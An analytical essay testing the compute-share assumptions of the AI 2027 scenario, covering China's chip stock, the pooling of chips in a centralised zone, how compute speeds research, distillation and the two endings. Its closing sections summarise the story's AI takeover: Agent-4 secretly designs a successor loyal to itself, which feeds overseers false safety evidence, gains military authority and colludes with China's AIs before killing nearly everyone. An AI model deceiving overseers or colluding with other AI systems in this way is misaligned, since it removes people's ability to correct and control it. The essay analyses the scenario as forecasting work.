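Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gave Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the four largest American owners. That figure included Huawei's chips and legal imports but not smuggled or rented chips. Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to the dataset on 30 April, so versions after that date give China a higher share (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

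| What the estimate includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips and legal imports (Epoch AI) | 1.1 million | Just over 5% |
| The same plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 1.8 million | 9% |
| All chips inside China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 9% |
| The same plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 14% |

The two estimates of 1.8 million agree partly by chance. ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips but includes about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon. According to a Chinese government speech that a reader cited in the comments on ChinaTalk's article, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations per second, with 16-bit numbers, so the figure would be about 1.6 million H100e if the speech used that measure.

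ChinaTalk's total, including rented chips, has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world stock. A colleague of the analyst, writing in ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but the second method involves even more guesswork than the first.

Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers put China's share higher, at about 15% in March 2025, compared with 75% for the United States. The dataset counted machines by location and covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few large sites could shift the result. It is also older than the estimates in the table, and China's share has fallen since. At the end of 2024, China had at most about 600,000 H100e from Huawei and legal imports, or 9% of Epoch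 AI's worldwide figure of 6.7 million. A year later, its share was 5%, as shown in the table. Dean's 9% for the four big companies was therefore about right as a share for all of China, although he applied it to a world stock that was too large.

### Whether 12% is too high

The 12% estimate looks about right, or even slightly low, as China's share of compute usage at the end of 2025. But the AI Futures Project describes its 12% as the share of chips that China smuggled, bought or made, and the best estimate of that share is 9%.

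The gap probably widened in 2026. China started the year with about 1.8 million H100e within its borders. Huawei adds 880,000, smaller Chinese designers perhaps 100,000 to 200,000, and legal H200s about 100,000. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, it adds another 300,000 to 500,000. China would then end the year with 3.2 to 3.5 million H100e, about 6% of a world stock of 53 million, compared with about 4.7 million in the story.

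China's share of compute use depends mainly on how much compute its companies rent. If they still rent only 1 million H100e, they will use about 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2026. If their rentals have grown as fast as the world's total compute, they will use about 11%. Beijing could add another percentage point by letting in the chips stored in Hong Kong.

The 10% for August 2027 is harder to reach. Even using Dean's figure for the world stock that month, which now looks too low, China would need about 7 million H100e. It would have to double the number of chips on its territory within eight months, just as its stockpile of foreign memory runs out. It could get close to 10% only by renting several million H100e abroad, and it could not move those chips to the secured site where China gathers its chips in the story.

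## Gathering China's chips into one project

A country's share of the world's AI compute helps it in a race only if a single project can use that compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a reply to readers who thought the scenario underrated China, estimates that the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%. But Google had only about 15% of the world's chips, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, its leading project could catch up despite the fivefold gap between the countries.

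In *AI 2027*, China pools its chips, which gives DeepCent about half as much compute as OpenBrain. Dean estimates that China's four largest technology companies together owned 9% of the world stock at the end of 2024, an average of just over 2% each. Without pooling, OpenBrain, with 20%, would have about nine times as much as a company of that size. The AI Futures Project considers its assumptions generous to China, because China centralises almost all its compute within about a year while the United States hardly centralises at all.

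### From shared ideas to a single site

In the story, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. A group of companies led by DeepCent then uses almost 50% of the country's AI compute, which would be about 6% of the world's. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, the companies at first share only ideas while they finish their own work. By the end of the year they also share models and divide tasks between their data centres. One site might train a model while another runs experiments.

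The other half of China's compute stays outside the group because it is spread over many small clusters or is already running services, especially the algorithms that recommend videos and posts. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand suggests that these algorithms are a smaller obstacle than the story implies. They account for about 30,000 of the 237,000 H100e used to run AI models in China, and many of them run on specialised chips that would be of little use to DeepCent.

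The Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) is a new site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a data centre for DeepCent and secure housing and offices for its researchers. From mid-2026, over 80% of China's new AI chips go there. Companies had already ordered most of the rest for other purposes. The CDZ's share passes 90% by the end of the year. In mid-2026 the site could power the largest single-site cluster in the world, but China is at least a year away from having enough chips to fill it.

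By February 2027, the CDZ has the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, draws 2 gigawatts and holds 40% of China's AI compute. A chart in the AI Futures Project's online edition shows that share reaching 70% in December. Concentrating the chips also makes them easier to defend. After China steals OpenBrain's model, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage, partly because the CDZ has no outside network connections.

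### Filling the CDZ with new chips

Whether the CDZ could grow this fast depends on how quickly China adds chips. If the site starts empty and receives a constant fraction of new chips, then

CDZ's share of China's compute = fraction of new chips sent there × (1 − China's stock at the start ÷ China's stock now)

Dean forecasts that the world stock will rise from 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. At a constant growth rate, it would reach about 26.8 million in mid-2026. If China holds 12% of the stock throughout, it would have 3.2 million H100e in mid-2026, close to the story's 3 million, and 5.6 million by the end of February 2027. Sending the CDZ 80% of the 2.4 million added since mid-2026 would give it 1.9 million, or 34% of China's compute. The table repeats the calculation for two later dates.

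| | End of February 2027 | End of August 2027 | End of December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100e) | 46.6 million | 73.7 million | 100 million |
| China's 12% | 5.6 million | 8.8 million | 12 million |
| Added since mid-2026 | 2.4 million | 5.6 million | 8.8 million |
| CDZ's share with 80% of new chips | 34% | 51% | 59% |
| CDZ's share with all new chips | 42% | 64% | 73% |
| CDZ's share in *AI 2027* | 40% | 60% | 70% |

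To match the story, the CDZ would need about 95% of China's new chips from the first day. If its share of new chips instead rose from 80% to 90% during the second half of 2026 and then stayed there, the CDZ would have 37% of China's compute in February and 65% in December. China could close the remaining gap by moving about 600,000 H100e of older chips to the site by the end of 2027.

The story's 40% seems to come from a simplified calculation. The footnote for February 2027 combines the doubling of China's compute since early 2026 with the CDZ's 80% share of new chips. If half of China's chips are new, 80% of that half is 40% of the total. But the CDZ has received chips only since mid-2026, so this calculation also includes chips that China acquired in the spring. In the story, China goes from 3 million H100e in mid-2026 to 5 million in February, so the CDZ's 2 million would equal all the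 compute added in between, rather than 80% of it.

China's 12% share of world compute does not affect these results as long as it stays constant, because it cancels out of the formula. If it fell, the CDZ's share of the country's compute would grow more slowly. With only 10% of the world stock in China at the end of 2027, the CDZ would reach just 68% of the country's compute even if it received all of China's new chips.

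China's actual chip supply is a bigger problem for the story. The estimates imply that China adds 1.4 to 1.7 million H100e within its borders in 2026. At that rate, 80% of eight months' supply would give the CDZ 0.7 to 0.9 million H100e by the end of February 2027, less than half of what it has in the story.

### The 10% in the summary

In its short summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says the CDZ has 10% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and receives all of China's new chips. The full story supports neither claim. The CDZ has 40% of China's compute in February 2027 and 70% in December. If China has 10% to 12% of the world's compute, those shares are 4% to 5% and 7% to 8% of the world total.

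The summary probably gives the CDZ the whole national project's share. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* has China pool 10 percentage points of its 15% in one national effort, without placing all those chips at one site. The gap between the CDZ's share and the project's is large in early 2027. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute in February, so if OpenBrain has 16% of the world's compute, DeepCent has 8%, or two thirds of China's 12%. About two fifths of DeepCent's chips would then be outside the CDZ, where they are easier to attack.

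### Who has China's chips

No public dataset divides China's AI compute by company. Epoch AI's ownership data put all Chinese buyers in one category, and its newer data on who uses the compute cover only five American developers. The available evidence, mostly on spending and sales, shows several large companies competing with each other.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the biggest buyer. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) puts the company's 2026 budget for AI infrastructure at about 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion. If ByteDance spent half of that on chips at $25,000 per H100e, roughly the price of an H200, it would get 600,000 H100e, only about 1% of the likely world stock at the end of the year. Some of its computing is also being built where Beijing could not easily pool it, such as a campus in Brazil that may eventually draw nearly a gigawatt.

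Alibaba and Tencent also buy chips on a large scale. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and that Alibaba's planned overseas spending on Nvidia hardware was higher.

Market shares give a less reliable picture. Alibaba had 23% of China's AI cloud revenue in the first half of 2025 and ByteDance nearly 13%, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Dataconomy. But ByteDance led the much smaller market for access to ready-made AI models, with 37.5%, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?* explains that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu can each claim first place by choosing a different measure. All these figures leave out companies'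 own computing. ByteDance's AI cloud revenue was only $390 million in that half-year, so most of its chips probably serve its own products.

The companies are also developing separate chip supplies. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, had sold chips equivalent to about 70,500 H100s, and Baidu's had sold the equivalent of about 25,800. Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame, and ByteDance designs some of its own chips. A national project would have to make all this hardware work together. In *AI 2027*, the stolen Agent-2 largely solves that problem within about a month, but without such help it could take much longer.

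ChinaTalk's demand estimate also divides training among five large companies, ten medium-sized labs, five state or military groups, and smaller uses such as simulations for self-driving cars. Together they would need about 128,000 H100e set aside for training, less than 5% of the compute available to China. This figure depends on a guess that training clusters run for only four months a year, and fewer chips would be enough if they ran longer.

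Even if China had pooled all the AI chips inside its borders at the end of 2025, it would have had only enough for one project the size of OpenAI's. Those chips came to about 1.8 million H100e, while OpenAI used about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI.

### What the state directs

The Chinese government has more direct control over foreign chips than over any others. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reported in September 2026 that Beijing might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip for professional computers. The industry ministry asked companies for their purchase plans and told some that it intended to approve them, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). ByteDance wanted about a million of the chips. This control over imports would help fill a CDZ, but the ministry has used it to supply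 companies separately.

The government is also connecting the country's data centres. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported that the ministry now monitors computing power nationwide and has approved 17 regional nodes to link it. China's total AI capacity in June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.2 million H100e. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) gives a figure of 788 EFLOPS for a year earlier, which did refer to 16-bit operations.

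The network is meant to spread access to computing. People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes a national platform where developers can choose from more than 2,000 computing products. A related programme moves data processing from the crowded east to western regions with plentiful renewable energy. One AI centre in the mountains of Hubei serves tourism, local government and satellite companies. Other schemes offer cheap computing to small businesses.

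This is close to the opposite of the CDZ, which takes new chips away from other users and puts them in one place. The network could still make later pooling easier, because the ministry would already know where much of the country's compute is. Distance alone would not necessarily prevent pooling, since OpenBrain's sites in the story are spread across the United States and work almost as one through fast fibre links. Small centres with different kinds of chips would be much harder to combine.

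China's official aims don't suggest a single AGI project. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI and are not trying to achieve AGI. China's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 9.8 million H100e by the same conversion. That is less than the 12 million H100e China would have in December 2027 if it held 12% of the world stock given by Dean. China may exceed its target, though, as it exceeded an earlier projection. Tao cites an IDC projection of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and the government later put the actual figure at 1,590.

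### Whether a CDZ exists

There is no public evidence of a site like the CDZ. The closest match in electricity is the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, which has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, over three times what the CDZ draws in February 2027. But a contract for power doesn't mean the chips are installed, and China Mobile is building several data centre parks for many kinds of customer. City projects are far smaller. Beijing, for example, planned to add 50,000 petaflops, or about 50,000 H100e, in the second half of 2026 (Deng, 2026, *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI*).

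A site that took 80% of China's new chips would be hard to keep secret, because the largest technology companies would suddenly find very few to buy. Domestic chips are scarce, but AsiaOne's sources expected Huawei to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2027, and ByteDance planned to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. A much smaller secret project could escape notice.

The pressure to pool chips is growing. In November 2026, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next major model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of compute persuades China's leaders to centralise. So far, the large companies have responded by moving parts of their own budgets to Chinese suppliers.

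If China opened a CDZ in January 2027, kept adding chips at the 2026 rate and sent 80% of the new chips there, the site would have 1.1 to 1.4 million H100e by December. That would be about a quarter of the chips in China, but little more than 1% of the world's AI compute.

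## How much research speed a larger share buys

Pooling chips helps DeepCent only if more compute makes its research faster. In *AI 2027*, compute runs the AIs that do the research and the experiments that test their ideas. The AI Futures Project measures the speedup from AI help with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without. The multiplier leaves out the gains from adding chips, which account for about half of AI progress today. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes total progress only about five times as fast.

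### What OpenBrain does with its compute

In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write and test code, and 25% for experiments. Dean puts the share for experiments slightly lower in that quarter, but expects it to reach 35% by the end of the year.

| Use of the leading lab's compute | 2024 | 2026 | April–June 2027 | October–December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
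| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 21% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The lab's total compute grows 60-fold between 2024 and the last quarter of 2027, and its compute for experiments grows about 500-fold, from 10,000 to 5.25 million H100e. The share for running AI researchers stops at 6% because Dean expects research labour to be plentiful by then. Running more of them would take chips from the experiments they need.

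Experiments still become the bottleneck. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but this only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a human, but together they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times.

### Two answers from one story

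A simple formula connects a compute lead to a lead in research speed:

relative speed = (compute ratio)ᵉ

The exponent *e* is an elasticity, which measures how strongly speed responds to compute. If *e* is 1, a lab with four times its rival's compute does research four times as fast. If *e* is 0.5, it is twice as fast, and if *e* is 0, the extra compute makes no difference. Solving for *e* gives

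e = ln(relative speed) ÷ ln(compute ratio)

In August 2027, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, and its multiplier is 25 to DeepCent's 10. If we treat the multipliers as research speeds, *e* is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.3. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute after the merger, and in February 2028 its multiplier is 200 to DeepCent's 150. *e* is then ln 1.33 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.2.

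DeepCent's multiplier depends heavily on which of these values is used. With the August value, its multiplier in February would be about 24 instead of 150. With the February value, its multiplier in August would have been 22 instead of 10.

Neither value isolates the effect of compute. In August, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 while DeepCent uses an improved version of the stolen Agent-2. DeepCent is two months behind, and its multiplier of 10 equals OpenBrain's in June, so the difference in models could explain the whole gap. But without the theft, DeepCent would have had an even weaker model and *e* would have been higher. The inputs are also uncertain. The AI Futures Project describes DeepCent as moving at half OpenBrain's pace, which gives an *e* of 1. The story's chip counts imply a compute lead of up to 2.7 to 1, which lowers *e* to 0.9 if the multipliers are right.

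The February figure depends heavily on American cyberattacks, which by then slow China's progress by 40%. It isn't clear whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes this slowdown. If it doesn't, DeepCent's actual multiplier is 90 and *e* is 0.5. If it does, DeepCent's multiplier would have been 250 without the attacks, higher than OpenBrain's, and *e* would be negative.

OpenBrain also lost time to safety work. It shut down Agent-4, which sped up research 70-fold, and replaced it with the more transparent Safer-1, which sped it up only 20-fold. OpenBrain didn't regain Agent-4's October level until January. The February multipliers are therefore for one project that restarted from a weaker model and another that never stopped. They also come only about three months after the merger, so the fivefold lead had little time to take effect.

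Even with these complications, the contrast conflicts with the scenario's own reasoning. By December 2027, AIs do all the AI research on both sides, and AI 2027 argues that brilliant human researchers can therefore no longer make up for a lack of compute. Compute should then matter more than it did in August, but in the scenario's numbers a fivefold compute lead gives a smaller advantage in research speed than a twofold one.

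A footnote gives a partial explanation, which is that multipliers above about 25 require AIs that are better than any human at choosing experiments and learning from them. A project with superhuman judgement might need fewer experiments, which would weaken the link between compute and speed. The footnote also calls the multipliers "highly uncertain estimates".

### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

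The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, written σ, determines how far a lab can make up for missing chips with better researchers. If σ is above 1, more or better research labour can replace experiments. If σ is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve, and a lab short of chips eventually gains almost nothing from better AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that a project with few chips could compensate with more research labor.

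The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute. Some ideas can only be tested on models close in size to the newest ones, and these tests cost more as models grow. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't speed up research unless the number of experiments also increases.

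Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments a lab could run constant, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used more compute for experiments and other research than for final training runs in 2024.

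The substitution debate matters less when two projects have equally good AIs and differ only in compute. Once AIs do all the research, a lab with twice the compute can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort then doubles whatever σ is. Research speed at most doubles, because parallel researchers may duplicate each other's work. So *e* can't exceed 1, and the 1.3 for August 2027 must partly reflect OpenBrain's better model.

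While humans still do much of the work, extra compute mainly buys experiments, and *e* is lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula for progress in software:

progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

With the same labour, *e* is 0.45. The formula comes from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt measures labour by how much faster people effectively work, so a fourfold gain means AI help is as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour that passes. In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, guessed that research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. That implies almost exactly the same labour exponent, but both figures are judgements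 rather than measurements.

| Value of *e* | Where it comes from | Speed with 2 times the compute | Speed with 5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | AI 2027, February 2028 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.45 | Greenblatt's formula, same labour | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | Upper limit in Whitfill and Wu's model, equal AIs | 2 times | 5 times |
| 1.32 | AI 2027, August 2027 | 2.5 times | 8.4 times |

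The most reasonable range for the scenario is 0.45 to 1. Within it, raising OpenBrain's share from 15% to 20% of the world's compute makes its research 14% to 33% faster. The merger, which raises the share from 20% to 50%, makes research 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast.

How well labour can substitute for compute still matters for a project that has fewer chips but can steal or copy good AIs. By Greenblatt's formula, DeepCent could match OpenBrain's pace with half the research compute if its labour were 1.8 times as productive as OpenBrain's. With a fifth of the compute, its labour would have to be 3.7 times as productive. If σ is close to zero, no improvement in DeepCent's AI researchers would make up for the missing compute.

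### Will a lead feed on itself?

A compute lead could also grow in value over time, because faster research produces better AI researchers. Whether this continues depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise the balance with a number called *r*, and if it is above 1, growth in AI labour outweighs the rising difficulty and progress keeps accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These suggest that the feedback loop could sustain itself, but they are based on limited data and provide little information about compute, on which the paper calls the evidence mixed.

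In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, fixed research compute caps research effort, however many AIs a lab has. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next one easier, which they consider implausible. If σ is above 1, there is no cap, and a project that is slightly ahead could extend its lead without adding chips.

The history of AI algorithms gives some support to the ceiling. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. A lab without much compute could easily have missed it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such methods might account for much of the measured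 progress in software, but that better data might instead explain most of it. Changing the statistical assumptions can also alter some estimates almost tenfold.

Defenders of rapid acceleration reply that better researchers can design small experiments that predict large-scale results, and so would need fewer large experiments. Past data can't settle this, because no lab has yet had AI researchers of the kind in *AI 2027*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing the question directly.

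*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. A single *e* does not distinguish between them. OpenBrain could ease a shortage of compute for experiments by moving chips from serving customers to research, as it does during 2027, but DeepCent has fewer chips to move.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

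METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence so far of AI speeding up real AI research. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

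Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part outsiders would most need to judge how much compute matters.

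METR's figure covers all progress, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the story's multipliers. If half of progress normally comes from algorithms and the other half continues at its usual pace, doubling the total requires a multiplier of 3 on algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026) reaches a similar 2.5 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. OpenBrain reaches 3 in January 2027, so if AI caused nearly all of the acceleration, Anthropic was about three months ahead of the story. It probably had a smaller share of the world's compute than OpenBrain's 16%.

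Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that researchers' productivity must have risen much more than the overall pace of algorithmic progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour productivity has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive. She estimates that labour is now about 10 times as productive, because a faster lab also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about 12 times.

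Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. By Greenblatt's formula, productivity must rise 3.5-fold to double progress through labour alone, but only twofold if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use chips separately from training.

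If Tadepalli is right, better AI researchers make a large share of compute more valuable, because a lab that can't expand its experiments benefits less from the same AIs. METR's assessment followed one company over time, so it can't determine the value of *e*. Doing so would require comparing labs with similar AIs and very different amounts of compute.

### Why Chinese models stay months behind

The closest available comparison is between Chinese and American labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady number of months behind the best American ones.

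In spring 2026, estimates of how far Chinese labs lagged behind the frontier ranged from three to eight months. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, and mentions estimates of about seven months for China as a whole. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, in line with these estimates. However, CAISI compared only public models. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true lag is longer if Chinese labs' unreleased models are not as far ahead of their public ones.

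A steady lag means that both sides are advancing at the same speed. Taken literally, equal speeds despite a tenfold difference in compute would mean that *e* is zero. With an *e* of 0.45, the American lab's research on algorithms would go 2.8 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. If both sides added chips at the same rate and that accounted for half of their progress, the Chinese lab would still fall about four months further behind every year. The lag has stayed steady mainly because a follower doesn't have to discover everything itself.

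Some of what a lab with less compute needs is public or spreads between companies. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But ideas also flow from Chinese labs to American ones, especially when the Chinese models are open, and American labs have more compute to test them. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas alone could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

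Training on a stronger model's outputs, or distillation, helps the follower more. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader has already paid for the failed experiments and long training runs that made those answers possible. The follower needs comparatively little data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

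Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several times over, but probably not tenfold. A fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to 2.5-fold. The savings vary widely between skills. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the smaller model scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%. On difficult science questions, it scored 62% to R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Distilled models can therefore look better on popular tests than they are in general use.

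Distillation also can't easily put a follower in the lead. The follower has to wait until it can use the stronger model, then gather data from it and train on that data, while the leader keeps improving its own models. The follower usually still needs its own large-scale training by trial and error to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task. The leader can also keep its best model private, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 and Agent-3. DeepCent gets around this by stealing Agent-2, which gives it the complete model at once instead of an imitation. The AI Futures Project estimates that even the much weaker Agent-1 would have made Chinese research almost 50% faster.

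China's lag may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. That summer, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, DW had described China as only a few months behind.

If the leader speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. If the pace doubles, seven months produce as much progress as 14 months did before. In the story, DeepCent is only two months behind in August 2027, but OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 during those two months, so the lag equals between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic progress at the speed of human researchers.

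## How each ending depends on the shares

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin in October 2027 with OpenBrain holding 20% of compute and China 10%. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the shares alone can't determine which ending happens. But they affect how risky a pause looks to the committee and how easily OpenBrain can recover from one.

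### The race ending

In October the evidence against Agent-4 is still circumstantial, while DeepCent, the Chinese project, is an obvious threat. Some of OpenBrain's executives and researchers argue that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they think are unlikely.

The size of the lead depends on how much slower DeepCent's research is and how quickly OpenBrain's is accelerating. OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 4 in March to 25 in August, so it doubles about every 1.9 months. A rival at half OpenBrain's speed is one doubling behind, and a rival at a quarter of its speed is two doublings behind:

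lead in months = 1.9 × log₂(OpenBrain's speed ÷ DeepCent's speed)

DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace in the story, which gives OpenBrain a lead of 1.9 months. This is almost the same as the two months the AI Futures Project chose.

The same difference in speed gives a much longer lead if progress is slower. If OpenBrain's multiplier doubled only once a year, a rival at half its speed would be a year behind. The pace of the takeoff therefore matters at least as much as the shares, and it is far less certain. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated that if AI could do all of a lab's coding by March 2027, superintelligence would arrive at a median date of April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

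A longer lead might not persuade anyone to pause. In October, OpenBrain's lead is considered too small to risk. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders reply, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project still expected a lead by itself to be of limited help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI, takes several inputs from an example that the group published that year, whose figures are judgements rather than measurements. In that example, the second-placed project is six months behind and the takeoff lasts 18 months, yet racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

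The takeover depends on whom officials trust. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then gives the committee convincing but false evidence that it is safe, and senior officials come to rely on its advice. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have regained control. None of this requires China to have 10% of the world's compute, although the rivalry helps Agent-5. In 2028 Agent-5 warns the US military about new Chinese weapons, and the generals let it make decisions that humans used to make. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

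In 2029 the two countries' AIs, both misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone the following year. Neither AI is bargaining on behalf of people, so a different balance of compute might change only how much each AI gets out of the deal.

### The slowdown ending

OpenBrain loses its whole lead by slowing down. The company cuts the connections between copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent models, which take until January to match it. This sets OpenBrain back three months, more than its two-month lead. In December the two projects have similar AIs, partly because cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25%.

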